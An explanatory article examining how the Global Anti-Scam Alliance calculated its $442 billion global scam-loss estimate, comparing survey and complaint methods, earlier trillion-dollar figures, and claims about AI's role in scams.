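# The Global Anti-Scam Alliance's estimate of $442 billion lost to scams, and AI's part in it

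## What was reported, and how scam losses are counted

On 10 October 2026, the news agency Bloomberg reported that scam victims in 42 countries had lost an estimated $442 billion the year before, and that artificial intelligence (AI) was making such crimes cheaper and easier to commit. The estimate comes from the Global Anti-Scam Alliance (GASA), a non-profit network in The Hague that publishes a yearly report called the Global State of Scams. GASA's *In the press* lists the Bloomberg article, with its date, under the headline "AI's Supercharging a Scam Economy Bigger Than the Cocaine Trade".

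The $442 billion figure was already a year old. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance (GASA) first published it on 7 October 2025, in the edition announced in its *Global Scams on the Rise* (2025). GASA estimated it by asking 46,000 adults about their losses and scaling the answers up to whole populations. The figure covers all kinds of scams, whether or not the criminals used AI. Life.ru's *Аферы дороже кокаинового рынка* (2026), a Russian summary of the Bloomberg article, states this plainly.

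Even "the year before" is approximate, because the survey ran in early 2025 and asked about the preceding 12 months, so most of the losses fell in 2024. *Tracking the unseen* (2026), from the United Nations' crime research institute (UNICRI), dates the same figure to 2024-25, which is closer.

### What Bloomberg reported about AI

Two days later, Taiwan's Liberty Times (自由時報) published a long summary of the article, *去年受害者損失4420億美元！AI正加速全球詐騙經濟* (2026). Most of it concerns how scammers are changing the way they organise. Under pressure from police, some groups are leaving the guarded compounds of Myanmar and Cambodia and setting up in flats, hotels and even vehicles, in places as far apart as Sri Lanka, Dubai and Albania. They can do so because almost everything they need is for sale online. A subscription to a kit for exploiting software flaws costs about $500 a month, a basic service for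 phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords or card details) can cost under $100, and sending malicious software to 10,000 email addresses costs one dollar. Sean Letz, who heads cybersecurity in Asia for the risk consultancy Marsh Risk, called scams "too cheap, too easy". One Chinese-language marketplace, Xinbi Guarantee, handled about $24 billion before American authorities seized its Telegram channels and cryptocurrency wallets in September 2026.

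This price list includes deepfake software, which makes audio, images or video that imitate a real person, alongside stolen data and money laundering. The article's firmest number on AI comes from the security company ZeroFox, which counted phishing pages on nine platforms where people build apps with AI. The count more than quadrupled over two years, to 10,600, according to Life.ru. Someone with no programming skills can now use an AI code generator to produce a convincing bank login page within minutes, put it on a free web address and start collecting passwords. The volume of such pages is still small compared with that of traditional operations, but it is growing steeply, according to 自由時報.

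These findings support the claim that AI lowers the cost of getting into scamming. They don't show what share of the $442 billion is due to AI, because ZeroFox counted pages, not victims or dollars. The periods also differ. ZeroFox did its research for the Bloomberg article, so at least part of the growth it measured presumably came after GASA's respondents had answered its survey.

Later reports soon dropped these limits. On the Russian news site Vesti, Верпета (2026), in *ИИ-технологии помогли мошенникам присвоить $442 млрд, пишут СМИ*, wrote that online scammers had taken the $442 billion with the help of AI, which attributes the whole sum to the technology. The American payments site PYMNTS got the number wrong in its headline, *Scamming Becomes $422 Billion Business With AI Assistance* (2026), and its description of the article ranks scam losses above the worldwide cocaine trade without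 qualification. The Taiwanese and Russian summaries have the more careful version, that the losses exceed *some estimates* of that trade.

GASA has also been imprecise about the figure. Its policy agenda for 2026 gives it as the amount lost to scams "across the 42 countries surveyed". On its website, *The global network to fight scams* describes the same $442 billion as money lost "worldwide to online scams". But the survey did not cover most of the world's countries, and many scams begin with an ordinary phone call.

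### What a scam is

A scam is a crime in which somebody deceives the victim into handing over money or information. *ScamGPT* (2025), a primer on generative AI and fraud, treats scams as one type of fraud and emphasizes that the victim acts "willingly", under a false belief about who is asking or what for. Card skimming lacks this element. A thief fits a hidden reader to a cash machine, copies the card and empties the account without any decision by the owner, who may not notice until the statement arrives.

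Phishing falls between the two. The victim types a password into a fake bank page, and the thief then makes the transfer. This is a scam by the definition above, because the victim gave up information under deception, but a bank may well record the transfer as an unauthorised payment, the same category as skimming. Surveys draw the boundary in different places, and this alone can change a total by a large amount.

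The main kinds differ in the story that the scammer tells:

- In a shopping scam, the victim pays for goods that never arrive or that are not what the seller advertised.
- In an investment scam, the victim puts money into a fund, a coin or a trading platform that is fake, often after seeing invented profits on a screen.
- In an impersonation scam, the criminal poses as a bank, a police officer, an employer or a relative and asks for an urgent payment.
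- In a romance scam, the criminal builds an affectionate relationship with the victim, usually online, and then asks for money.

Types of scam can overlap. In "pig butchering", long typical of the compounds in Southeast Asia, weeks or months of courtship lead up to a fake investment. Slow schemes like this may make up a shrinking share of scams, since the Bloomberg article cites a finding that nearly two thirds of victims now pay within 24 hours of the first contact. In GASA's 2025 survey, shopping scams affected 54% of victims, while investment scams and "unexpected money" scams (a prize or an inheritance that the victim can collect after paying a fee) each affected 48%. These shares add up to 150%, so many respondents must have reported more than one type. They also measure the proportion of victims rather than of money lost, which can range from $50 at a fake shop to a pension on a fake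 trading platform.

### Who GASA is

GASA brings together companies, public bodies and non-governmental organisations. It does research and works on policy and on sharing intelligence about scams. Its managing director is Jorij Abraham (Saiyasombut, 2026, *Estimated US$136.5b lost to scams, fraud across Asia in past year*). Its website lists chapters in Brazil, Mexico, Indonesia, the Philippines, Singapore, South Korea and Thailand (Global Anti-Scam Alliance, *Global Anti-Scam Summit America 2026*). It held summits in San Francisco and Bangkok in the autumn of 2026.

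Companies take part in much of this work. Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software to banks, was GASA's partner for the 2025 report. Mastercard and the caller-identification app Whoscall joined GASA in releasing a 2026 report on Asia, Meta helped bring about the Bangkok summit, and the investment platform Moomoo became a member in November 2026. A seller of fraud detection gains from a large estimate of losses, whereas Meta has reason to dislike one, since scammers find victims through its platforms. According to the Bloomberg article, Meta has removed more than 16 million accounts linked to scam centres and 65 million scam advertisements since 2025. The $442 billion figure therefore comes from an organisation with a cause, working with companies that have a stake in the subject. That does not make the figure wrong, but it is a reason to judge it by how it was calculated rather than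 by who published it.

### Complaints and surveys

There are two basic ways to find out how much money scammers take. One can add up the losses that victims report to the police, a regulator or a consumer agency, which gives complaint data. Or one can ask a sample of the population and scale up the answers, which gives a survey estimate:

total loss = number of adults × loss rate × mean loss

The loss rate is the share of adults who say they lost money in the period, and the mean loss is the average amount those adults say they lost.

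Complaint data usually understate losses, because many victims never complain. Some are ashamed. A photograph caption in Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026) describes a man interviewed by the Associated Press who had lost $800,000 of his retirement savings and had not told most of his family. Others think the sum is too small to report or, more often in poorer countries, do not know where to report it. Surveys also reach people who never complained, but each answer stands for thousands of people who were not asked. A few very large or mistaken answers can therefore outweigh the rest, and the resulting estimate tends to be too high.

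An invented country of 1,000 adults illustrates both problems. In one year, 50 of them lose money to scams: 45 lose $200 each and five lose $5,000 each, for a true total of $34,000. Twenty of the victims complain to the police, including three of the five who lost $5,000. A pollster interviews 100 adults and multiplies the losses they report by ten.

| How the losses are counted | Victims | Total |
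|---|---|---|
| The truth | 50 | $34,000 |
| Complaints | 20 | $18,400 |
| Complaints, after the police open an online form and ten more victims use it | 30 | $25,200 |
| Survey that happens to reach five small losers | 50 | $10,000 |
| Survey that reaches four small losers and one large one | 50 | $58,000 |
| Survey that reaches five small losers and one person who wrongly enters a $5,000 loss | 60 | $60,000 |

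The police count includes a little over half of the money lost. It also rises by 37% when the online form opens, assuming one of the ten extra complainants lost a large sum, even though the scammers have taken no more money. So a rise in complaints may not mean a rise in crime.

If the pollster samples 100 people, the sample will include none of the five large losers nearly 60% of the time, making the estimate far too low. About a third of the time it will include exactly one, making the estimate far too high. These errors would average out over many samples, and a larger sample would shrink them. False answers do not average out, because a victim who forgets a loss removes only that loss from the total, while there are 19 non-victims for every victim and any of them can add a loss by misremembering a date or clicking carelessly. Nobody can report a negative loss to offset these additions.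 Interviewing more people does not help, because the number of careless answers grows with the sample.

GASA's survey averaged about 1,100 respondents per country. In a country with some 265 million adults, roughly the number in the United States, each of 1,100 respondents represents about 240,000 adults. If the man who lost $800,000 had been one of them, his answer alone would have added more than $190 billion to the national total. Researchers therefore often leave out the largest answers, which is called trimming. This guards against errors and freak results but also excludes some real losses.

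Published figures show an equally wide gap between the two methods. Americans reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2024, 33% more than in 2023, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency with its own complaint system, counted $12.5 billion that year. The FBI's center covers a broad range of cybercrime, while the commission covers fraud through all channels, online or not.

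To account for unreported losses, the Consumer Federation of America (2026) adjusted the FBI's figure to $119 billion, for direct losses to individuals alone. This implies that the FBI's count includes only about one lost dollar in seven. GASA's finding that 59% of victims never report would justify a much smaller correction, to about $40 billion, if reporting always meant reporting to the FBI and if victims who didn't report lost as much on average as those who did. Neither is likely. A victim who told only the bank has reported the scam, but the FBI may never hear of it. The reliability of an adjusted complaint figure therefore depends on its assumption about who doesn't report, and here two defensible assumptions give estimates that differ by a factor of three.

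Complaint totals and survey totals are not directly comparable because they measure different things. UNICRI cites the FBI's $16 billion and GASA's $442 billion in consecutive sentences, and a reader could easily conclude that the United States suffers less than 4% of global scam losses. The gap mostly reflects the difference between victims who filed a complaint and people who answered a questionnaire.

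The Global Anti-Scam Alliance (GASA) also switched from counting reported scams to surveying people. The third edition of its Global State of Scams, presented in *Scammers are Winning*, also covered 42 countries but used reported scams. It put losses at $47.8 billion, up 15%, while the number of reported scams nearly doubled, from 139 million in 2019 to 266 million in 2020. GASA attributed that growth mainly to the pandemic but partly to more countries starting to report online fraud, and it warned that definitions and reporting methods differed strongly between countries. The 2025 estimate of $442 billion is more than nine times as large. Scams may well have grown in the years between, but because the method changed, comparing the two figures doesn't show by how much.

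## Before 2025: the estimates of a trillion dollars

The Global State of Scams began as a count of complaints. The edition published in October 2021 put losses for 2020 at $47.8 billion on that basis. Its publisher was ScamAdviser, a website-checking service under the same management as the Global Anti-Scam Alliance. ScamAdviser thought the total was probably a small fraction of the real losses, since at most 15% of consumers report a scam, and in some countries less than 3%.

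A year later, the Global Anti-Scam Alliance's *Online Scams have Become a Global Epidemic* put losses for 2021 at $55.3 billion and the number of reports at 293 million. This edition covered 48 countries, and GASA had to use whatever figures each could supply. Some had figures only for phishing attacks or "cyberincidents", some did not separate online from offline fraud, and most official sources gave no amounts of money. GASA called its total a rough underestimate and said that surveys of victims gave a better picture. In the United Kingdom, for instance, a survey put the number of fraud offences in 2021 at 4.5 million, while the reporting bodies had received 965,161 complaints.

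The same edition gives estimates of the share of scams that victims report: 5% in Canada, 9% in Israel, 13% in Australia, and between 12% and 17% in France and the Netherlands. Dividing $55.3 billion by 17% gives $325 billion, and dividing it by 5% gives $1.1 trillion. Both calculations assume that an unreported scam costs as much as a reported one, which is doubtful, because people have more reason to report a large loss. A trillion dollars was therefore conceivable on the complaint data, but only if the reporting rate was close to the lowest estimate, 5%.

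GASA then ran a survey, as it had recommended. On 10 October 2023 the Global Anti-Scam Alliance (2023) warned of an "international emergency" and estimated losses over the previous 12 months at $1.026 trillion, nearly 19 times the total it had published a year earlier. Most of that increase must come from the change of method, since GASA had switched from adding up complaints to scaling up the answers of 49,459 people.

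### From answers to national totals

The Global Anti-Scam Alliance (GASA) found most of its respondents through Pollfish, a company that shows surveys inside mobile apps and offers rewards such as an extra life in a game. *The Global State of Scams* (2023) acknowledges that respondents were more often men than women, especially in developing countries, and mainly aged 35 to 44 with a university degree. GASA corrected for age and education, but such corrections can't show whether someone answering questions to get back to a game remembered a loss accurately. Two University of Twente researchers, Luka Koning and Marianne Junger, were among the authors, so the survey was not entirely GASA's own work.

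GASA's *The State of Scams in Singapore* (2024) explains that the organization used the survey-estimate formula given earlier to turn the answers into national totals. Feedzai's *A colossal $159 billion lost to fraud and scams* (2024) gives the inputs for the United States from the 2023 survey, in which about 23% of respondents had lost money, $2,663 on average. With about 260 million adults, that makes 60 million victims and $159 billion in losses, which matches the published total.

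The Global Anti-Scam Alliance's *37 Billion Reasons* allows the same check for two countries in the 2024 survey, this time by working backwards from the published total to the number of adults it would require.

| Country | Share who lost money | Mean loss | Published total | Adults implied | Actual adults, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (2023 survey) | 23% | $2,663 | $159 billion | 260 million | 260 million |
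| Thailand (2024 survey) | 28% | $1,106 | $17.2 billion | 56 million | 55–58 million |
| Malaysia (2024 survey) | 32% | $2,726 | $12.8 billion | 15 million | 25 million |

The published inputs reproduce the total for Thailand but not for Malaysia, where they give almost $22 billion, assuming 25 million adults. The most likely explanation is a misprint in Malaysia's loss rate, because GASA describes the country's 32% as "slightly smaller" than Thailand's 28%. A rate of about 19% would fit both the description and the total.

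The sums mostly come out right, but some of the inputs came from small samples. In 2023 GASA had 433 respondents in China. About 35% of them said they had lost money, so the estimate for a country with 1.1 billion adults rested on the losses of some 150 people. Each respondent stood for about 2.6 million adults, and a single answer that was $10,000 too high would have added $26 billion to the total. GASA removed outliers "depending on the country" but gave no rule for setting the cutoff. With samples this small, the choice of cutoff can affect the estimate more than actual scam activity that year.

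GASA left bitcoin losses out of its 2023 estimate because the questionnaire could not record amounts smaller than one bitcoin. This lowered the estimate, since investment scams often use cryptocurrency. GASA also counted identity theft, which 21% of respondents had experienced, and this raised the estimate. In the 2024 survey this category became "stolen credentials" and included the use of somebody's card details without consent. Much of that is theft that doesn't involve deceiving the victim, so it falls outside the definition of a scam used here.

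### From 43 countries to the world

GASA presented the trillion dollars as a worldwide loss, but neither its 2023 report nor the 2024 Singapore edition describes any step for extending the estimate from the countries it surveyed to those it did not. The method ends with a total for each country. In the Global Anti-Scam Alliance's *New GASA Report Estimates $688 Billion in Scam Losses Across Asia* (2024), extrapolation means scaling up individual answers, in that case 24,731 of them.

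GASA may have scaled the sum up to the rest of the world in a way it did not publish, or it may have added up the surveyed countries and called the result global. Its published percentage is some evidence for the second. GASA equated $1.026 trillion with 1.05% of global GDP, which implies a GDP of about $98 trillion. That is closer to the surveyed countries' combined output of roughly $95 trillion than to the 2023 world output of about $105 trillion. The evidence is not conclusive, since GASA may have used an older figure for world GDP.

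If the total is a plain sum, it leaves out about a quarter of the world's people, and applying GASA's method everywhere would have produced an even larger number. This omission matters less than how heavily the total depends on a few big countries. Asia's $688 billion is two thirds of a trillion-dollar total, and most of Asia's adults live in China and India, where the 2024 survey had 1,000 respondents each.

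### The 2024 edition

GASA and Feedzai published the next Global State of Scams on 7 November 2024. Of the 94,954 people they approached, 58,329 completed the survey. Sample sizes bore little relation to population, with 9,630 people in Thailand, 2,500 in the United States and 269 in Switzerland. GASA weighted the results by population, which stops Thailand from dominating the global percentages but adds no information about India. GASA counted 42 countries, but its list has 43 entries, including Hong Kong, and the samples add up to 58,329 only if all 43 are included.

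The new total was $1.03 trillion, an apparent rise of 0.4%. "Very little has changed in the last 12 months," Jorij Abraham, managing director of the Global Anti-Scam Alliance (GASA), said in its *International Scammers Steal Over $1 Trillion in 12 Months* (2024).

But in 2023 GASA asked people how much they had lost in the incident that affected them most, while in 2024 it asked how much they had lost to all scams over 12 months. In most countries in the 2023 survey, victims had been scammed about one and a half times each, so the new wording should by itself have raised the total. Either something else lowered it by a similar amount, or the two totals agree by chance.

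The country figures suggest that chance played a large part. The mean loss of American victims rose by a third between the two surveys, from $2,663 to $3,520. In Singapore it fell by 40%, from $4,031 to $2,428, and a contributor to the Singapore edition took this as a sign that the country's efforts were working. But according to an interview on government policy in the same document, losses in Singapore had risen by more than 70% in 2024. The two measures can move in opposite directions because a sample of 1,199 people will usually miss the few enormous losses in the official figures, and GASA may remove any it does catch as outliers. When the country figures vary this much, the world total can stay the same even if actual losses change.

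### What the surveys asked about AI

In its 2022 summary, written weeks before the release of ChatGPT, GASA attributed the growth of scams to digitalisation, inflation and the rise of ready-made scam kits, and did not mention AI. None of the survey questions printed in the 2023 report concerned AI either. AI does come up in the expert interviews that fill much of that report, but mostly as a defence, such as a Taiwanese chatbot that checks suspicious messages. One exception is a mention of heavier penalties for deepfake fraud in Taiwan.

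In its 2024 questionnaire, GASA asked two questions about AI. One was what AI can be used for, with options such as writing a fraudulent text or mimicking a voice. The other was "Do you think Artificial Intelligence (AI) was used in an attempt to scam you?" Respondents could say yes for a text message, a chat, a voice call, a picture or a video. Worldwide, 31% did not know. In Singapore, only 14% thought they had received no AI-made scam message, and GASA titled the result "Most respondents think that AI was used to scam them". Feedzai's regional director wrote in the same document that 38% reported AI and nearly a third were unsure.

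These answers are weak evidence of what scammers were doing. A person who receives a fluent message cannot tell whether a human or a language model wrote it, and the respondents had just read a list of ways AI can deceive. More importantly for the trillion-dollar estimate, the question was about attempts. Somebody could answer yes because of a fake video that hadn't fooled them, and then report a loss to an ordinary fake shop. GASA published no breakdown of losses by whether the victim suspected AI, and even that would have been little help in determining what caused the losses.

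GASA and its partner, Feedzai, nevertheless emphasized AI when they presented the results. GASA warned that generative AI lets scammers produce realistic images, scripts, videos and voices in seconds, but said banks could detect the patterns it leaves. Feedzai sells AI products, and its *More Than US$1 Trillion Lost to Scams in One Year* (2024) included a subheading on the "urgent need for advanced AI solutions".

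### How the trillion spread

The figure was easy to remember and had no competing estimate, and other organisations repeated it with few of its qualifications. The Australian consumer group CHOICE cited the $1.026 trillion and the share of global GDP while criticising technology platforms for lax protections. USA Today's *Scam losses worldwide this year are $1 trillion* (2024) reported the new total a week after its release. The story later carried a correction that gave the previous year's losses as "$1.026 billion", which is too low by a factor of a thousand.

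The GSMA, the trade association of the world's mobile operators, used GASA's $1.03 trillion estimate to support a claim about AI. In *Towards an inclusive digital nation*, a report on the "scam economy" for the association, Okeleke (2025) wrote that AI had significantly enhanced scammers' tactics, and that the marked increase in scams in recent years was evidence of this. Okeleke then argued that the constant rise in scams was doing great financial damage, with GASA's estimate as the main illustration. The estimate does not support this argument, because it had barely changed since the previous survey, as Abraham said when announcing it. Even a steep rise could have had other causes, including several that Okeleke lists, such as the low cost of reaching victims online and the difficulty of policing across borders. The GSMA, too, had an interest in the subject, since its report promotes a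 scheme through which operators can supply anti-fraud services to businesses.

The trillion-dollar estimate also remained in use after the Global Anti-Scam Alliance (GASA) replaced it. The 2025 edition of GASA's *Global State of Scams* used a different method and estimated losses at $442 billion. In *Global Scam Losses Fell 57%*, the trade site Commsrisk openly disbelieved the drop. In November 2025, a month after GASA published the lower figure, the software company SAS was still citing $1.03 trillion for 2024. SAS's *US$1 trillion and counting* announced a report for banks titled *AI-Powered Solutions for a Trillion-Dollar Problem*.

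## The survey of early 2025 and the calculation of $442 billion

The Global Anti-Scam Alliance (GASA) found most of its 2023 respondents through mobile apps. For the 2025 edition it worked with Opinium, a research agency that recruited from online panels, which are pools of people who have signed up to answer web surveys. GASA says Opinium surveyed 46,000 adults in 42 markets with a 15-minute questionnaire. Most markets had 1,000 respondents, but the United States had 2,500, the United Kingdom, France and Germany had 2,000 each, and Ireland had 500.

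Opinium set quotas for age, gender and region so that each sample would resemble the adult population, then weighted the answers to correct any remaining imbalance. This should have prevented a surplus of men like the one in the 2023 sample. But Opinium set no quota for education, and 49% of respondents had a university degree, a far higher share than among adults in India, Kenya or Indonesia. That may push the estimate up a little, since 26% of highly educated respondents lost money, against 23% of all respondents. The online panel also excluded people without internet access, and it was not a probability sample, in which every adult has a known chance of selection.

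The survey weighted responses within each market but not between markets. The much-quoted result that 23% of adults worldwide lost money is the 10,732 respondents who reported a loss divided by 46,000. New Zealand, with four million adults, therefore counts as much as India, with about a billion. Europeans make up 38% of the sample. The dollar estimate avoids this problem because GASA scales up each market's losses using that market's adult population.

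### The months the survey covers

The global report's fieldwork dates, 26 February to 14 March 2025, are those of the American sample. GASA's *State of Scams in New Zealand* (2025) gives the same dates. British respondents had finished by 10 March, according to *£9.4 billion stolen from UK consumers in a year* (2025), a release from Cifas, the fraud prevention service that co-published the British results. GASA's *State of Scams in Denmark* (2025) dates the Danish survey to 7–20 March.

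Opinium asked everyone about the previous 12 months. An American who answered on the first day could include losses from as early as 26 February 2024, and a Dane who answered on the last day could include losses up to 20 March 2025. The recall window therefore runs from about March 2024 to March 2025. About four fifths of it is in 2024, and in these four countries it includes at most eleven weeks of 2025. For the Philippines, BusinessWorld's *Over 60% of Filipinos targeted by financial scams, report says* gives the window as February 2024 to February 2025.

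"2025" is thus the year of the edition rather than the year of the losses, but GASA and its partners have confused the two. The introduction to GASA's *State of Scams in the United States of America* (2025) states that 70% of American adults "fell victim to scams in 2025". GASA published that sentence in September, six months after it had finished surveying Americans. A Vietnamese report on the same survey, Nguyen's *Singapore scam victims lead Southeast Asia in losses, averaging $2,132 each* (2025), was more accurate and dated the losses to "last year".

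### What counted as a scam

Question 8 was "Have any of the following scams happened to you", and it covered the last 12 months. It listed eleven types of scam and an "other" category, each with a short definition. Under most of the definitions, the respondent must have been deceived into paying money or handing over personal or financial information, which matches the meaning of a scam used here. Some categories are broader than their labels suggest. The romance category, for instance, also covers a caller who pretends to be a family member.

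Two categories, blackmail and identity theft, include crimes that don't require deception. Blackmail requires only a threat. Identity theft covers any use of someone's personal information, such as a credit card, without consent, and any break-in to a bank, email or social media account for financial gain. Someone whose card was skimmed could therefore truthfully answer yes. Identity theft was the fourth most common type, at 42%, behind shopping, investment and unexpected-money scams. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance doesn't give losses by type, so nobody can subtract the card thefts from the $442 billion.

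Respondents also ticked surprisingly many categories in question 8. The shares for the twelve categories add up to 491%, so the average respondent in this group ticked nearly five. Yet in GASA's Danish edition, where the shares add up to a similar 461%, the average victim had experienced only 2.4 scams in the year. One explanation is that people put several labels on a single event. For example, a Malaysian respondent described a call from a fake tax officer, which the report lists as an investment, shopping, impersonation and charity scam.

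It's also unclear whether the scams in question 8 had succeeded. The headline result is that 57% of adults had "a scam experience", which a footnote defines as "An experience, whether successful or not for the scammer". That contradicts the definitions, most of which describe somebody who has already paid or given something away. At least some respondents seem to have followed the looser meaning. One New Zealander, whose case GASA lists as a fake invoice scam, described getting an email about an overdue bill and then noticing that it had spelling mistakes and came from the wrong address, but didn't mention paying.

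According to a note in the global report, Opinium put question 8 to the 27,198 respondents whom scammers had contacted, and 26,817 of them (99%) said that at least one of the scams had happened to them. If "happened" meant that the scam had worked, almost everyone contacted by a scammer had fallen for one, which is hard to believe when 13% of adults meet an attempt every day. Either many respondents counted failed attempts, or the note is wrong about who received the question. The note may be wrong because 70% of the sample, more than 32,000 people, had said earlier that they were exposed to scam attempts, which is about 5,000 more than the 27,198 it reports.

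Feedzai's *5 Key Takeaways from the GASA Global State of Scams 2025 Report* (2025) interprets the same figure in two ways within a few lines. It first says that 57% of adults "have been scammed in the past year", then gives 57% as the chance that a scammer has ever contacted a given adult. The figure of 23% who lost money is more reliable, because those respondents had to name an amount.

They did so in question 13, which asked, "in total, how much money did you lose to scams?" Its answers are the only ones about money used to calculate the $442 billion. The question again covers 12 months and asks for one sum, so ticking five types for one phone call did not multiply a respondent's loss. Respondents were to include money they had since recovered, in part or in full.

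### From 558 Americans to $64.8 billion

GASA turned the answers into national totals with the same formula as before. The global report works through one example, the United States. Of 2,500 American respondents, 558 had lost money:

558 ÷ 2,500 = 22.32%

22.32% × 267,081,433 adults = 59.6 million people

59.6 million × $1,086.70 = $64.8 billion

The Danish and New Zealand editions contain the same calculation in their own currencies.

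| Market | Respondents who lost money | Adult population | Mean loss | National total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 558 of 2,500 | 267,081,433 | $1,086.70 | $64.8 billion |
| Denmark | 249 of 1,000 | 4,851,818 | 5,730.80 kroner ($831) | 6.9 billion kroner ($1.0 billion) |
| New Zealand | 225 of 1,000 | 4,020,539 | NZ$3,351.50 ($1,915) | NZ$3.0 billion ($1.7 billion) |

All three sums are correct. The British inputs are also consistent. Cifas reports that 20% of adults lost money, £878.60 on average, for a total of £9.4 billion. These figures imply an adult population of about 53 million, which is close to the real one.

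The $442 billion covers only the 42 markets. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance says that earlier editions "extrapolated results to the global population" and that it has permanently stopped doing this. Those editions had not described any extrapolation, and the GDP percentage given in 2023 suggested a simple sum. The new total excludes Russia, Bangladesh and all but four African countries, yet the report's key findings page describes it as money lost "worldwide".

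Figures have been published for some of the markets, including the United States, Denmark, New Zealand and the United Kingdom (about $12 billion). Nguyen reports $23.6 billion for six countries in Southeast Asia, GASA's *State of Scams in Taiwan Report* (2025) gives $2 billion, and The Standard's *Scam losses in Hong Kong total over 53b* gives HK$5.3 billion (about $0.7 billion). These twelve markets come to $106 billion, roughly a quarter of the total. The other $336 billion must come from the remaining 30, which include China, India, Japan, Brazil and most of Europe. The survey had 1,000 respondents in China and 1,000 in India, with each group representing about a billion adults.

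### Leaving out the largest losses

Before calculating the averages, GASA excluded at least the top 2% of reported amounts in every country, and up to 5% in countries with many extreme cases. The exclusion was automatic, so it removed any large enough amount, whether it was a real loss or a typing error. If the man mentioned earlier who lost $800,000 of his savings had been in the sample, his loss would almost certainly have been excluded.

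It isn't clear whether the percentages apply to the loss reports or to the whole sample. Cifas says the rule leaves out the top 2–5% of loss reports. But the Global Anti-Scam Alliance adds that 5% in practice meant removing up to 50 respondents, which is 5% of a full national sample of 1,000. No country had enough loss reports for 5% of them to reach 50. In the United States, 5% of the loss reports would have been about 30.

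The total can depend heavily on whether the 2% is cut from loss reports or from all respondents. In the invented country used earlier, 45 of 1,000 adults lost $200 each and five lost $5,000 each, for a total of $34,000. If a pollster questions all 1,000, dropping the top 2% of loss reports removes one person and leaves $29,000. Dropping the top 2% of all respondents removes 20 people, including all five who lost $5,000, and leaves $6,000.

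The response counts in the report don't settle which reading is correct. When Opinium asked how the scammer had received the money, the base was 11,447 people who had lost some, but the base for the amounts lost was only 10,732. If trimming explains the gap, GASA removed 715 people, which is more than 5% of the loss reports but less than 2% of the full sample, so neither reading fits exactly. In Denmark the gap is only eight people out of 257. Some of the missing respondents may not have known how much they had lost.

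GASA warns in the report that readers should treat comparisons with earlier years "with caution", because it had changed the sampling, the data cleaning and the scope. The American figures are an example of why caution is needed. The number of American victims was practically the same as in the 2023 survey, but their total losses were less than half as large, because the mean loss had fallen by 69% from the $3,520 GASA reported in 2024. Scammers are very unlikely to have started taking so much less from each victim between one edition and the next, so most of the fall probably came from the trimming. The end of global extrapolation cannot have contributed, since it does not affect national figures.

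*New Zealand's Scam Epidemic* (2025), published by GASA's partner Netsafe, an online safety organisation, says that the country's losses rose by 30%, from NZ$2.3 billion in 2024 to NZ$3 billion in 2025. Yet the New Zealand edition that Netsafe was presenting contains the same warning against such comparisons as the global one. Losses there may have risen, but the survey can't establish that, or that American losses collapsed, because its method changed between the two measurements.

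### Who lost money, and how much

In both South America and Africa, 41% of respondents lost money, compared with 25% in the Middle East, 24% in North America, 22% in Oceania, 20% in Europe and 19% in Asia. The highest national rates in the report are 53% in Kenya, 44% in Argentina and 39% in Pakistan. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance stated in its press release that "up to one in four adults" lost money in South America, Africa and Oceania, which is much too low for South America and Africa.

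Oceania had the highest share of people who reported a scam experience, 73%, but a fairly low loss rate. GASA thinks this may reflect greater awareness. It could equally mean that Australians and New Zealanders were more willing to count a failed attempt as an experience, as the respondent with the misspelt invoice did.

Mean losses follow a different pattern, with mostly rich countries at the top. These averages cover only people who lost something, after trimming, and GASA converted them into dollars.

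| Market | Mean loss |
|---|---|
| Austria | $2,885 |
| Saudi Arabia | $2,511 |
| Australia | $2,384 |
| Belgium | $2,219 |
| Singapore | $2,132 |
| New Zealand | $1,915 |
| Canada | $1,648 |
| United Kingdom | $1,137 |
| Switzerland | $1,091 |
| United States | $1,087 |

In the ten markets with the lowest averages, among them India, Indonesia, Egypt and Pakistan, the mean was between $113 and $192. Much of that difference reflects income. But Sweden is also among the lowest ten, and income can't explain why its mean was so far below the $831 in neighbouring Denmark. With about 200 loss reports in a country, the average can change a lot depending on whether a few large answers fall just above or just below the cutoff.

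The ranking omits Japan, although the Global Anti-Scam Alliance (GASA) writes elsewhere in the report that Japanese victims had the highest average loss of all. GASA left out markets where too few respondents had lost money. Scams seem to be less common in Japan. According to GASA's *State of Scams in Japan* (2025), only a little over a third of adults had encountered one, half the share in the whole sample. If the total covers all 42 markets, it must still include an amount for Japan, a country of more than 100 million adults, calculated from an average that GASA thought too weak to rank.

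Regional averages also need care. GASA's *State of Scams in Southeast Asia* (2025) covers 6,000 respondents, of whom one in five lost money. Nguyen gives the region's losses as about $660 "per adult", but that average must exclude adults who lost nothing, and the typical victim lost far less. The figure matches the unweighted average of the six national means, which gives Singapore's $2,132 the same weight as Indonesia's much smaller figure, although Indonesia has nearly fifty times as many people.

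The same goes for comparisons between age groups. In the United Kingdom, people aged 29 to 44 lost £1,456.90 on average, more than three times as much as those aged 45 to 60, and Cifas presented this as part of a worrying trend towards younger victims. In Denmark, the older of these two groups lost nearly five times as much as the younger. Each Danish average comes from well under 200 people, so a handful of answers may explain the contrast. There is better evidence that younger adults lose money more *often*. Across all markets, 27% of those aged 18 to 28 and 26% of those aged 29 to 44 lost money.

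### How victims paid, and what they got back

Bank transfers were the most common way of paying a scammer, used by 29% of those who lost money. Credit cards followed at 18%, debit cards and digital wallets at 17% each, PayPal and peer-to-peer payment apps at 14% each, and cryptocurrency at 11%. The mix depends on how people in a region normally pay. Digital wallets reached 32% in Asia, and in Oceania credit and debit cards were both more common than bank transfers. Because these percentages count victims rather than money, cryptocurrency could account for much more than 11% of the losses if the victims of large investment scams favour it, but the survey results don't include amounts by payment method.

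All 26,817 people with a scam experience were asked how much time passed between their first and last contact with the scammer in the most recent case. For 47% it was minutes and for another 17% it was hours, so 64% of these scams ended within a day. This is probably the basis for Bloomberg's statement that nearly two thirds of victims pay within 24 hours, but the figure measures the length of contact rather than the time to payment, and most of the respondents had lost no money.

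Among those who lost money, 74% reported it to the bank or payment service, and 30% recovered at least some of the money. Recovery was most common in Oceania, at 44%, and the Middle East, at 42%, and least common in Africa and South America, at about 20%. Only 13% of all victims told the police and 9% used a national reporting website, which helps explain why complaint data are so incomplete. One in five did not report the scam to anyone, though GASA counted even telling a friend as a report.

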